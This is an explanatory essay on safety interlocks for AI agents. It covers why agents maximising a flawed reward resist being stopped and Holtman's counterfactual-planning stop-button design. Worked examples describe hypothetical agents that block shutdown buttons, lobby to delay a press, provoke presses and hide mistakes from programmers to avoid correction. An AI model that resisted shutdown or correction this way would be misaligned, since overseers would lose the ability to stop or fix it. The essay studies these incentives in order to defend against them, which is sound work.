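# Safety interlocks for AI agents with imperfect reward functions

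## Why an agent with a flawed goal resists being stopped

A safety interlock is a mechanism that stops a machine when certain conditions are met. Microwave oven doors and the guards on industrial presses have them. Neither machine does anything that could affect whether its interlock works. An AI agent that plans ahead is a harder case. It observes its surroundings, predicts where each available action would lead, and picks the action that scores best against a goal. The interlock is part of those surroundings, so the agent's plans can include actions that affect the interlock.

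Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes such agents with a few terms that recur throughout the subject. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent reads its sensors and takes one action, and its surroundings change. The reward function, *R*, gives each step a score. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each situation. To compare policies, the agent adds up the rewards it expects from each, and scales down the later ones by a discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1. A reward one step ahead counts for γ times its face value, a reward two steps ahead for γ² times, and so on. The total is the expected utility,

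E[*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …],

and the agent follows the policy that makes it largest. (A real machine could only approximate this in a complicated environment. The reasoning below survives the approximation.)

The agent's behavior then depends on the reward function *R*. People either write *R* by hand or have a machine learning system derive it from examples, and Holtman expects some inaccuracy both ways. A hand-written function may miss cases its writers didn't think of, and a learned one is less reliable on cases unlike the examples. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar problem in a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. They used genetic algorithms, programs that improve designs by repeated variation and selection, to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting designs met the letter of the specification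 by using the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

A flawed reward function becomes more dangerous as the agent gets better at searching for plans. Suppose a warehouse robot is rewarded for each parcel it moves, and the reward function doesn't mention fire exits. The robot will prefer a plan that moves 101 parcels and blocks an exit with boxes to one that moves 100 and keeps the exits clear. Anything the reward function omits has zero weight, so even the smallest gain in parcels outweighs any amount of harm to it. A weak planner may never find the plan that blocks the exit. A stronger one searches more plans and has more means of carrying them out, so it finds more ways to gain a little reward by doing serious harm. Better prediction doesn't solve this, because the robot can foresee the blocked exit and still give the plan the same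 score.

People therefore want to be able to stop the machine once they see what it is doing, but they may not see it in time. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, warns that the discovery of a loophole "might not always be a survivable event", so he wants both a carefully designed reward function and a way to stop the agent.

### What a stop button does to the sums

Suppose an agent with a stop button earns 10 per step, with γ = 0.9, and predicts that people will press the button after two steps. It can instead use the first step to block the button, which earns nothing in that step but lets it run indefinitely afterwards.

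| Step | Leave the button alone | Block the button |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 9 | 9 |
| Third | 0 | 8.1 |
| All later steps | 0 | 72.9 |
| Expected utility | 19 | 90 |

The agent blocks the button because *R* rewards work, a press ends the work, and the agent can prevent the press while giving up fairly little reward. It has no wish to survive, and nothing in the table represents fear or hostility.

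The agent doesn't need to be confident of success either. If blocking works with probability *q*, and people stop the agent on schedule when it fails, the attempt is worth 9 + 81*q*. This is more than 19 when *q* is above 10/81, or about 12%.

The discount factor matters much more. At γ = 0.5, leaving the button alone is worth 15 and blocking it only 10, so this agent lets people stop it. Blocking becomes the better option above a γ of about 0.62, and at 0.99 it is worth 990, against 19.9 for leaving the button alone. Thornley (2024) proves a general version of this in *The Shutdown Problem*, for a wider class of agents than those that maximise expected utility. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up early on to prevent (or to cause) a later press of its button. This is awkward because patience also makes an agent useful for long tasks.

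An agent can resist being stopped even when its shutdown mechanism works flawlessly. In his 2020 paper Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. It earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car before people press a "stop petrol car production" button and loses 2 for each one afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of the sixth step. In each step the agent can build ten cars of either type, or build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Lobbying reduces its reward for that step by 2, because it builds one fewer petrol car, but each further step of petrol production earns 10 more than a step of electric production. After a press the agent switches to electric cars, as it should. But in every run where it had any lobbying power, it lobbied for delay. When one round of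 lobbying bought two steps of delay, the agent lobbied every other step, and people never pressed the button.

### Where the argument comes from, and where it fails

The standard source is Omohundro's conference paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which opens with a chess-playing robot. He argues that without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation, explains that a robot can't play chess if it is turned off or taken apart, so it gives a very low score to any action that lets either happen.

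The same reasoning applies to changes to the agent's goal. An agent that maximises *R* predicts that a later version of itself with a different goal will do worse by *R*, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Soares and colleagues point out that this holds even if the agent works out that its programmers meant something else, because it still judges the correction by its current *R*. Such an agent may therefore have an incentive to hide the mistake.

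Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. They also arise only under certain conditions, which some machines don't meet.

An agent that cannot foresee a shutdown has no reason to prepare for one. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did. Even an agent that foresees a shutdown cannot resist it without the means to do so. Holtman observes that designers can easily keep a self-driving car stoppable by putting the off switch where nothing the car controls can damage it or keep people away from it. That protection lasts only while the agent cannot build or take over new actuators, and he thinks any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection can. Thornley notes that AI companies are already giving their agents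 web browsers and robot limbs.

The agent may also have nothing to gain by carrying on. The impatient agent with γ = 0.5 is one example, and *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) gives others. If an agent can reach its goal by delegating the work or starting a process that nobody can reverse, it loses nothing when people switch it off, though switching it off may not stop the work. An agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes can have a reason to keep the button working, because their interventions can raise its expected score. Designs such as the off-switch game, where the agent is unsure of its own goal, build on a related effect.

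A more general objection, which Clark attributes to the philosopher Gallow, is that an agent with randomly selected desires has no better than even odds of making choices that promote its own survival. Clark replies that random desires are irrelevant because an early shutdown, by definition, sets back any goal that takes continued operation to achieve. This reply looks right for an agent that collects reward step after step, but it gives only the direction of the incentive. Clark concedes that without a magnitude, it doesn't predict what an agent will do. Shutdown tests on real models are needed to find out whether trained AI systems treat shutdown as a loss at all.

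### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares and his co-authors, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of Oxford, turned the problem into a specification. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the default incentive to resist. As a small test case they took an agent with a shutdown button and asked what its overall goal would have to look like. They listed five requirements:

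1. The goal must give the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button. An agent that acts on expected utility will respond to a press only if responding scores higher than carrying on.
2. The goal must give no incentive to prevent a press. Otherwise the agent may disable the shutdown code, keep people away from the button or talk them out of using it, and a mechanism that works on paper never gets its chance.
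3. The goal must give no incentive to cause a press. An agent that gains by shutting down, but cannot reach its own button, might do deliberate harm so that alarmed people press it.
4. The agent must have an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too. If an agent writes the software for the heavy machinery on a building site, stopping the agent is little use while the machinery runs on.
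5. In all other respects the agent should pursue its normal goal. A machine that does nothing would pass the rest of the list, and Thornley worries that developers forced to choose between a stoppable agent and a useful one may choose the useful one.

The second and third requirements are in tension. Suppose the designers give the agent in the table a bonus for shutting down, worth *B* at the outset. Leaving the button alone is now worth 19 + *B*. If *B* is below 71, the agent still blocks the button. If *B* is above 81, shutting down beats the 100 it would earn by running undisturbed for ever, so the agent has a reason to provoke a press that nobody had planned. The safe range in between exists only because blocking reduces the agent's reward by 10, and it shrinks as that penalty shrinks. Soares and colleagues prove in their own model that too small a bonus gives the agent a reason to prevent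 the press and too large a bonus gives it a reason to cause one. Holtman found the same pattern in his factory. At one setting of lobbying power, he varied the reward for electric cars built after the press. The agent lobbied for a later press at 1.5 and an earlier one at 2.5, and didn't lobby at exactly 2.

Designers would have to make the agent indifferent to shutdown before it starts, and keep it indifferent while it runs. If the reward it expects from continuing later rises sharply, an agent that was indifferent will have a lot to lose from being shut down.

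Goldstein (2024) finds the third requirement less pressing and, in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends agents that aim at their own shutdown. Goldstein argues that such an agent will push its off-button if it has access to it, so one that worked out how to escape human control would shut down instead of doing harm.

Soares and colleagues reject the other obvious fix, which is to penalize the agent for tampering. The agent would still gain from keeping people away from the button, so it would look for ways to do this that the designers' definition of tampering doesn't cover. They compare this fix to repairing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

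They knew of no design that met all five requirements. They saw a particular tension between the fourth and the fifth, because it was unclear how much of its normal work an agent should give up to keep its sub-agents stoppable. Holtman claims that his 2020 design meets all five. He also describes an agent from a companion paper that provably meets them but is still less corrigible than one would like, so the requirements are better read as a minimum.

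### Direct and indirect incentives

Holtman's 2021 paper distinguishes two reasons an agent can have to interfere with its button. One is a direct incentive, which exists when triggering the interlock would itself change the agent's expected reward. In the table, a press makes the agent lose all its income from the third step onwards, and that loss is its only reason for blocking the press.

If pressing the button instead had no effect on what the agent expects to earn, leaving it alone would be worth 100 and blocking it would be worth 90, so the agent would leave it alone. Holtman's counterfactual planning design is based on this idea. The agent chooses its actions using an internal model of the world in which the interlocks do nothing.

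Even after that change, an agent can have an indirect incentive to control the interlock if doing so helps some other plan that earns reward. Holtman imagines an agent that makes paperclips and considers threatening people unless they help. It may predict that the threat will work better if they cannot get to the stop button. Suppose the agent has ten steps and normally earns 10 in each. If it spends the first step blocking the button, it earns nothing in that step but 12 in each later one, for a total of 108 instead of 100. The agent therefore blocks the button, even though it calculates that a press would not reduce its reward.

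*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal test that helps find such cases. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if it can change its utility by influencing that variable. The test is to let the agent's decision affect the outcome only through that variable, hold everything else at its default, and see whether utility changes. For example, a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks has an incentive to shift the user's opinions if doing so gets more clicks, even if opinions aren't part of the reward function. Applied to a stop button, the test would detect the frightened paperclip workers as well as the lost income. One change to the agent's calculation removes the direct incentive. The indirect ones depend on what *R* rewards and how the agent expects people to react, and Holtman advises mapping them and managing them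 separately.

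## How a counterfactual planner is built

An agent that plans ahead involves two worlds. Holtman calls the world it acts in and observes the learning world, which for a deployed agent is the real world. The planning world is the agent's internal model of the future, which it uses to compute its best action. Designers normally want this model to be as accurate as possible, but in a counterfactual planner they deliberately make it wrong in one respect, such as whether a stop button works.

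### Reading the diagrams

Holtman draws each world as a diagram of nodes joined by arrows, and introduces the notation with a dice game. An arrow means that the value at its tail helps determine the value at its head. Two round nodes hold the numbers on a green die and a red die, and an arrow runs from each into a third node, which holds the score. Above each die's node is a rule that picks a random number from 1 to 6, and above the score's node is a rule that adds the two numbers. A computer could play the game by following the arrows and writing a value into each node.

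A counterfactual world is a second diagram made by editing the first. Suppose the red die in the edited game has a 6 on every side, and the green die falls the same way in both games. The edited game then has the higher score whenever the ordinary red die shows anything but a 6, which happens five times out of six.

Diagrams of agents also use square nodes for decisions and diamond nodes for rewards. The arrows into a square show what the agent can observe when it decides. A typical diagram has a row of round nodes for the state of the agent's surroundings at each step and a row of squares for the agent's actions, with arrows from each state and action into the next state. Holtman counts sensors and motors as part of the surroundings, so the arrows into and out of the squares represent signals entering and leaving the compute core, the hardware and software that turn sensor readings into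 actions.

The squares start without a rule for choosing actions, and the diagram is used to define one. Putting a trial policy into every square turns the diagram into an ordinary simulation, whose expected utility is the expected discounted sum of the values in its diamonds. The optimal policy is the one that maximizes this expected utility.

### One time step

Take a packing machine that can run fast or slow. It packs 10 parcels in a fast step and 9 in a slow one, but a fast step sometimes ends in a jam, and clearing the jam takes up the whole of the next step. Its reward is the number of parcels, and γ is 0.9. The true rule by which its surroundings change, *S*, gives the probability of each possible next state for any current state and action. The machine doesn't know *S*, so in each step it does the following:

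1. It adds an entry to its observational record, *o*, consisting of the previous state, the action it took and the state that followed. The record may start out empty or already contain data from earlier runs, including runs in a simulator.
2. Its learning system turns the whole record into a prediction function, *L*, which approximates *S*. If the record contains ten fast steps and one jam, a simple learning system will put the probability of a jam at 10%.
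3. It builds a planning world. The current state *s* goes into the first node, *L* becomes the rule that fills in the later states, and *R* fills in the diamonds.
4. It computes the best policy in that planning world. With a 10% chance of a jam, running fast whenever possible is worth about 91.7 and running slow is worth 90, so the best policy is to run fast.
5. It performs the first action of that policy in the learning world. At the next step it starts again, with one more entry in the record and a new planning world.

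After 100 fast steps, the record might contain 20 jams. *L* now estimates the probability of a jam at 20%, which lowers the value of running fast to about 84.7, so the machine switches to slow. It then collects no more evidence about the fast setting, so if the jams were bad luck, its estimate stays too high. To avoid this, many learning agents occasionally take a random action. Holtman adds random actions through a separate rule that overrides the plan with a fixed probability.

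A learning system can make *L* exactly equal to *S* in a toy world, but hardly ever in a complicated one. Holtman asks only that *L* be close enough to *S* after some time, by a standard that depends on the application, such as a minimum score on a benchmark test. This standard doesn't include the reward function, so an agent can count as a good learner even if it doesn't use what it has learned to maximize its reward in the learning world. Holtman thinks this separation makes his safety designs possible.

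### From a factual planner to a counterfactual one

The packing machine is a factual planner, an agent whose planning world predicts the learning world as well as its learning system allows. In Holtman's definition, its policy in the learning world is

π(*o*, *s*) = πₚ(*s*), with *L* = ℒ(*o*),

where ℒ is the learning system and πₚ is the optimal policy in the planning world p that the agent builds from *s*, *L* and *R*. If *L* equalled *S* from the start, this would be the ideal reward-maximiser of the textbooks.

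A counterfactual planner has the same kind of record and learning system, and it also performs in the learning world the action that is best in the planning world. The only change is that its designers deliberately make the planning world different from the learning world. In Holtman's simplest example, the agent runs indefinitely, but its planning world ends after a fixed number of steps.

The same planning world can be factual for one machine and counterfactual for another. In a factory with no stop button, the packing machine's planning world is an accurate forecast. If the owners install a button that halts the machine but leave the planning world unchanged, it becomes counterfactual, because the machine plans as if it could keep working after the button is pressed. Holtman builds his emergency stop this way.

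Holtman uses his diagrams as specifications, instructions to the people who build the agent. No observation the agent makes can refute them, so it would be misleading to call the model a false belief. Suppose a dice player throws two ones and writes down a score of 12. This would refute a diagram of the game meant as a theory, but if the diagram is a specification, the player has made a mistake. In *Graphical World Models, Counterfactuals, and Machine Learning Agents* (2021), a shorter introduction to the same ideas, Holtman uses this distinction to answer critics who object that such models treat the agent's policy as fixed, when a real agent might tamper with its own compute core. The model would be flawed as a theory of real machines, but as a specification it requires the builders to make sure that the policy stays as they wrote it.

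The distinction matters because learning tends to correct false beliefs. Designers could try to keep an agent ignorant of its stop button, but a curious agent may well discover it, and if it is a factual planner it will then have a reason to interfere. In a counterfactual planner, the designers write the coarse structure of the planning world by hand and the learning system supplies only *L*. More data should make *L* more accurate, but the structure stays the same. *L* may correctly predict that someone will press the button at noon, and the agent in the planning world will still be working at one o'clock. (This assumes that *L* contains no serious mistakes of its own, which can bring the incentive back.)

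Holtman had already described this kind of blindness in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), for an agent whose reward function people can replace. In his simulations, the agent had a fully accurate model of the world but chose its actions as though its reward function would never change. He compares it to a government agency that grants solar panel subsidies under the current rules until new ones take effect, even if its staff know the grants are failing. Project teams do something similar when they list cancellation as a risk but declare it out of scope. They don't lobby their managers to keep the project alive, so the managers stay in control.

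Counterfactual planning needs a planning step that engineers can access. The agents in Holtman's 2021 paper are model-based reinforcement learners, which predict the results of their actions with an explicit model. Model-free systems learn directly which actions earn reward, so they have no separate planning world to edit. In theory, engineers could train such a system by rewarding it whenever it does exactly what a counterfactual planner would do, but Holtman warns that this might take impractically long. He suggests adapting each architecture individually instead, and thinks this would be straightforward for the stop button. In *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021), written for a less technical audience, he proposes that regulators could require powerful commercial AI systems to use a "specifically incorrect world model". He calls this option promising but unfashionable.

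### Indifference

Designers edit the planning world to make the agent indifferent to something. Holtman defines this for a single node X. Take the planning world p and make a copy, q, in which some other rule D fills in X. Work out the best policy in q from scratch. The agent is indifferent to X if

U_p = U_q for every D,

that is, if its expected utility stays the same whatever anyone forces on the node.

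Suppose the system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks shows two posts in a row to a user who starts out calm. Each post can be measured or angry. A calm user gives a measured post 5 clicks and an angry one 4. An angry post also makes the user angry, and an angry user gives the next post 9 clicks if it is angry and 3 if it is measured. With no discounting, a factual planner shows two angry posts, for an expected total of 4 + 9 = 13 clicks.

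This planner is not indifferent to the user's mood before the second post. It can get at most 10 if someone forces the mood to stay calm, but it gets 14 if someone forces the mood to be angry, because it can show a measured post first and still have an angry user for the second.

The diagram often makes this arithmetic unnecessary. A node is on a path to value if the arrows lead from a decision, through the node, to a reward. If the agent's actions can affect a node but no path to value runs through it, the agent is indifferent to that node, because nothing that happens there can affect a reward. The first condition excludes nodes like the user's initial mood. No path to value runs through that node because no action can change it, but a different initial mood would still change the number of clicks.

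Everitt and colleagues prove a closely related result for diagrams with a single decision. An instrumental control incentive over X, the kind they test for in the recommender, is possible only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a reward. Without one, either the decision has no effect on X or X has no effect on the reward, so acting through X achieves nothing. They also prove that whenever such a path exists, some choice of rules for the nodes would create the incentive, though the actual rules may not. A missing path is therefore good evidence of safety, but if there is a path, more work is needed to tell whether the incentive exists. The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

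Researchers have used variants of this test for other questions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) looks for a path from X to a reward, so it also identifies things an agent would gain from controlling but cannot influence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) examines intention, which concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. It proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility.

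All these tests depend on the diagram being accurate. A diagram of the real world may be missing an arrow that should be there. Designers have more control over a planning world because they write the program that computes it and can leave an arrow out.

### The design recipe

Holtman gives a four-step procedure for making an agent indifferent to a chosen node while it still pursues *R*:

1. Draw the learning world, including the observational record.
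2. Draw a planning world that projects the agent's surroundings. Turn the policy nodes into decisions and add reward nodes that use *R*.
3. Find every path to value through the chosen node, and break it by deleting or rerouting arrows. Designers may also delete nodes, or add new ones for the rerouted arrows to start from.
4. Write the agent definition that links the two worlds, as in the formula for the factual planner.

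To make the recommender indifferent to the user's mood before the second post, the designers have to break two paths from that mood to the second reward. The first is a direct arrow, which they reroute to start from the user's initial mood. The second goes through the second decision, because the agent can see the mood and choose a post to suit it, so they delete the arrow from the mood to that decision. The planning world now scores both posts as if the user were still calm.

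| Posts shown | Clicks in the factual planning world | Clicks after rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Measured, measured | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Measured, angry | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Angry, measured | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Angry, angry | 4 + 9 = 13 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

The edited planner shows two measured posts. It gets 10 clicks instead of a possible 13, but no longer gains anything by making the user angry. Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar fix, in which the system earns reward for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences.

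Indifference doesn't make the agent protect the user's mood. If a calm user gave angry posts 6 clicks instead of 4, the edited planner would show two of them for the clicks, and the user would end up angry as a side effect. The planner also builds a new planning world at every step. If something else has made the user angry in the meantime, the new world starts from that anger and the planner favours angry posts. Everitt and colleagues note a related problem with their own repair, which needs a model to predict what the original user would click. The model fails if its training data already include the effects of earlier posts.

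The recipe works best for things that engineers can isolate in a separate node. The signal from a button or an input terminal is easy to isolate because it reaches the compute core as a digital value. A person's mood is much harder to isolate because it may be spread across a learned model that nobody can interpret. Holtman similarly argued in 2020 that nobody can build a sensor that reliably detects when people are being manipulated, whereas his safety layer needs only input signals that are easy to provide.

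Designers can always make the agent indifferent by cutting enough. If they delete every reward node, every policy scores zero, so the agent is indifferent to everything. It is also useless, because *R* no longer influences what it does and it follows whichever policy its tie-breaking rule picks. The hard part is deciding which arrows to cut so that the agent still does useful work.

### Why two diagrams

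The diagrams with squares and diamonds are called causal influence diagrams. They are adapted from influence diagrams, which analysts traditionally used to help people make decisions. Everitt and his co-authors used them instead to predict how a machine learning system will behave when trained towards an objective. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws a range of published safety proposals this way, one diagram each, so that readers can compare their assumptions.

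One of those proposals, Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, is a clear forerunner of Holtman's method. An oracle is a system that answers questions about the future. If it earns reward for being right, it may prefer self-fulfilling answers. For example, it could predict that a company's shares will be worthless within a week, and if enough people trust the prediction, the company may collapse. Armstrong's oracle instead earns reward for predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. The 2019 paper draws the actual and counterfactual outcomes side by side in one diagram, and its authors expected the same type of solution to work for many other incentive problems.

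In Holtman's version of the oracle, the people in the planning world always see a blank screen. However, the learning system may have no record of blank screens to learn from. Armstrong's design avoids this problem by occasionally withholding an answer in the real world. Holtman suggests that the system could also learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would have been as uninformative as a blank screen.

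Holtman tried to draw his 2020 agent as a single diagram, but the same diagram also fitted the unsafe agent he was comparing it with. The safety feature was a correction term inside the reward function, and the diagram's arrows show only which values go into a reward, not how the reward is calculated from them. He abandoned several other notations before he dropped the correction term and gave the agent two diagrams.

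A counterfactual planner is defined with two diagrams, one for the learning world and one for the planning world, because what happens in the world and what the agent takes into account when it plans can differ. In a single diagram, the same arrow would have to represent both. For example, a stop button has to affect what the agent does in the learning world but must not affect the reward the agent expects in the planning world, so engineers draw that connection only in the learning world diagram. They can also combine several safety mechanisms in one agent by making several edits to the same planning world.

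## The emergency stop button

Holtman's SI agent is a counterfactual planner with safety interlocks. It has a stop button and two automatic limits, and all three work through a single variable, the mode *M*, whose value is either go or stop. The agent can observe the mode in the learning world, but the planning world has no such variable.

Two rules define how the agent uses the mode. The first is its policy:

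π(*o*, *s*, *m*) = πₚ(*s*) if *m* = go, and Null if *m* = stop.

As before, *o* is the observational record, *s* is the current state and πₚ is the best policy in the planning world. The current mode is *m*, and Null is the action of doing nothing. The agent plans as the packing machine did when it is in go mode, but its program ignores the plan in stop mode.

The second rule, μ, sets the mode:

μ(*o*, *s*, *m*) = stop if *m* = stop, or if stop_pressed(*s*) is true, or if the agent has passed its limit on running time or power; otherwise go.

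The function stop_pressed(*s*) is true when someone is pressing the button in state *s*. The condition "*m* = stop" makes a stop permanent, even after someone releases the button, because once the mode is stop, the rule returns stop at every later step. Neither rule changes the mode back to go, so people have to restart the agent from outside.

The formula for μ doesn't specify whether a button press takes effect in the same step or one step later. Holtman writes that the power limit can stop the agent before it takes even the first step of a dangerous plan, which is possible only if the program updates the mode before it picks an action. The example below assumes that order. With the opposite order, the agent would carry out one more planned action after the press. The delay may hardly matter if the machine acts a hundred times a second, but it could be serious if the machine makes a single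 large decision each day.

### One press in two worlds

The agent in the background example earned a reward of 10 per step, with γ = 0.9, and predicted that people would press its button after two steps. Suppose it now follows Holtman's two rules. At the first step it builds a planning world, and its prediction function *L* correctly predicts the button press.

| Step | Learning world | Planning world built at the first step | Discounted reward in the planning world |
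|---|---|---|---|
| First | Mode is go; agent works | Agent works | 10 |
| Second | Mode is go; agent works | Agent works | 9 |
| Third | People press the button; mode becomes stop; agent does nothing | People press the button; agent works | 8.1 |
| Fourth | People release the button; mode stays stop; agent does nothing | People release the button; agent works | 7.29 |
| All later steps | Agent does nothing | Agent works | 65.61 |

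In both worlds, stop_pressed(*s*) becomes true at the third step. In the learning world, this changes the mode, which changes what the agent does. But in the planning world, no rule connects the button to the agent's actions, so the agent keeps receiving rewards, which add up to 100.

Blocking the button would still be worth only 90, so the agent leaves it alone and works for two steps. Then people press the button and the agent stops, having collected a discounted reward of 19 in the learning world.

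A more patient agent is no longer more dangerous. At γ = 0.99, in the planning world, the value of leaving the button alone is 1,000 and the value of blocking it is 990. The difference is the 10 that the agent loses in the first step if it blocks the button. It is the same for any discount factor, so the trade-off that Thornley describes doesn't arise.

Designers also don't have to tune a bonus for the SI agent. In this example, an agent rewarded for shutting down needs a bonus between 71 and 81, and if its work became five times as valuable, the bonus would have to be between 355 and 405. The SI agent would then compare 500 for leaving the button alone with 450 for blocking it, and would still leave it alone. Provoking a press is no more attractive than blocking one, since it would also be worth 90 at the original values if it used up the first step.

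Soares and colleagues wanted the agent's goal to give it an incentive to shut down. The SI agent stops without such an incentive, because its program returns Null when the mode is stop, much as a microwave oven stops when someone opens the door.

All these results depend on blocking the button reducing the agent's reward. If blocking didn't affect the reward, both plans would be worth 100 and the agent's choice would depend on its tie-breaking rule. If stacking crates in front of the button made the work slightly faster and added 0.1 to the first step's reward, the agent would stack them there.

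### Why this differs from hiding the button

A factual planner that doesn't know about its button would also compare 100 with 90 until it found out. It might find out by seeing people stop a similar machine, or by reading its own design documents on the internet. The value of leaving the button alone would then fall from 100 to 19.

A secret button is also hard to use without revealing it. Every test gives the agent evidence that the button exists, and so does every real emergency if people restart the agent with its record intact. The SI agent's button doesn't depend on secrecy, so people can test it openly every day.

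Learning will not correct the SI agent, however, even though its record will show that it stops working after a press. *L* describes only how the agent's surroundings respond to its actions, and the rule that makes the agent take the Null action after a press is part of π and μ. After a press, the record fills up with steps in which the agent did nothing and no work got done. *L* can learn from these steps what happens when the agent does nothing, but they don't show that the agent's motors would have failed to respond if it had acted.

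Engineers therefore don't have to find and delete the learned model's concept of being switched off. Holtman argues that if *L* equals *S* exactly, the agent provably has no direct incentive to interfere.

### Would a clever enough agent see through it?

The agent's goal is *R*, and the button prevents it from collecting *R* in the long run. A common objection is that an agent intelligent enough to notice this will develop a reason to remove the button, whatever its designers intended.

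Holtman replies that this treats two agents as one. The planning world agent has *R* as its reward function, but it loses nothing when people press the button. The learning world agent loses its income after a press, but it has no reward function. It follows π, so it either copies the planning world agent's action or does nothing.

The reply doesn't depend on describing the one machine as two agents. The machine takes the first step of whichever plan would earn the most if the button did nothing. It never looks for the action that collects the most *R* in the real world. The objection is right that blocking would collect more, but this doesn't show that the machine will block.

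Making the agent more intelligent doesn't obviously change this. A better learning system makes *L* more accurate, so the agent predicts the press more precisely. A better search finds better plans for the planning world, where blocking the button still loses the agent 10 and gains it nothing.

The agent could even have accurate knowledge of its own behavior. Each entry in the observational record shows what the agent did in a given state, so a second learning system could use the record to predict the agent's policy. That system might correctly predict that the agent will do nothing after a press. Holtman considers such a system but never uses its predictions to build a planning world. Knowing about the stop would give the agent a reason to resist only if that knowledge entered the calculation that picks its actions.

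Holtman adds a second argument for readers who insist that a rational agent must have a reward function. They can give the learning world agent this one:

*R*^π = 1 if the agent's action is the one that π prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

The agent now earns 1 at every step, including steps when it obeys a button press by doing nothing. With γ = 0.9, its expected utility is 10, the highest possible value. Blocking the button at the first step would break the policy and reduce the total to 9. By this measure, the SI agent is perfectly rational when it lets people stop it.

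This second argument proves very little about safety. Someone could write the same kind of reward function for a factual planner that blocks its button or a machine that drives into a wall, and each would count as perfectly rational. Holtman acknowledges that the construction can make any behavior count as rational. The argument does counter the claim that rationality alone forces an agent to remove its interlocks. The evidence that this agent leaves its button alone comes from the planning calculation.

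*R*^π also works better as a description than as a goal. A factual planner that maximized it would have no direct incentive to block the button, because obeying a press yields as much reward as working. But it would stop receiving reward if someone cut the power to its compute core, so it could have a reason to guard the power supply.

Holtman's first reply is also limited, because it applies only to a machine that keeps computing π as its designers specified. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the problems agents face because they are part of their environment, stresses that such an agent is a physical system whose parts can change and work against each other. The SI agent's actions can affect its own compute core, and a component inside the core might pursue something other than the best plan in the planning world.

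Engineers can also accidentally bring back the incentive to block the button. Suppose they run several versions for a month and keep the one that collects the most reward in the learning world. If one version has an error in its learned model that leads it to block the button, it collects 90 while the others collect 19. The engineers will choose the faulty version unless they look at why the others stopped. Their selection process favors higher *R* in the learning world, even though none of the versions had that objective.

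Engineers could easily make this mistake, because researchers usually judge an agent by how close it comes to the highest possible reward. By that standard the SI agent does badly here, scoring 19 out of a possible 90. Holtman suggests that this measure has made the stop button problem look harder than it is, because researchers who use it overlook designs like his.

### What the agent doesn't do

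An agent that plans as if it will keep working doesn't prepare to stop. For example, an SI agent operating a crane might correctly predict that someone will press its button at noon. It would still start another lift at 11:59, because its plan assumes the lift will continue past noon. When someone then presses the button, the load is left hanging in the air.

A factual planner penalized for abandoning loads would have a reason to lower the load first and a reason to keep people away from the button. Holtman's edit removes both reasons, since both depend on the agent expecting a press to stop it.

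The agent also has no incentive to maintain the button. Suppose a wire has come loose and repairing it would take a tenth of the first step. The repair is worth 99 to the agent, compared with 100 for ignoring the wire, so the agent ignores it. For the same reason, it won't spend effort reporting that the button has stopped working or clearing a blocked path to it. Unless *R* happens to reward such work, people have to inspect and repair the button themselves.

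Designers can make up for some of this in the reward function. The crane's *R* could subtract 2 for every step in which a load hangs over a walkway. The penalty would apply whether or not anyone was about to press the button, so it would create no direct incentive to influence button presses. The crane would choose safer routes all day, with some loss of output, and people could stop it at any moment with less risk. A penalty for being mid-lift when someone presses the button would be less useful, because it would give the crane a reason to avoid presses during lifts, and keeping people away from the button might be the easiest way to do that.

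### Doing nothing or shutting down

The Null action is the simplest way for the agent to stop, but it isn't always safe. Holtman mentions that a more advanced design could replace Null in the definition of π with π_shutdown, a policy prepared in advance for bringing the machine to a safe state. For the crane, this policy might be to lower the load onto clear ground, apply the brake and switch off.

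Builders of industrial machines have faced the same choice for a long time. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the actuators, the motors and other parts that make the machine move. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarizes them from the European edition:

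| Category | How the machine stops |
|---|---|
| 0 | The control system cuts power to the actuators immediately, and the stop is uncontrolled |
| 1 | The actuators keep their power until they have brought the machine to a controlled stop, and then the control system cuts it |
| 2 | The actuators bring the machine to a controlled stop and keep their power |

*Protective stop and emergency stop*, a page from the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, shows how small the difference can be in practice. A category 0 stop cuts power to the drive units at once, while a category 1 stop first uses the servo motors to stop the robot and cuts power about a second later. Category 1 is the default for the stop input that is active in automatic mode.

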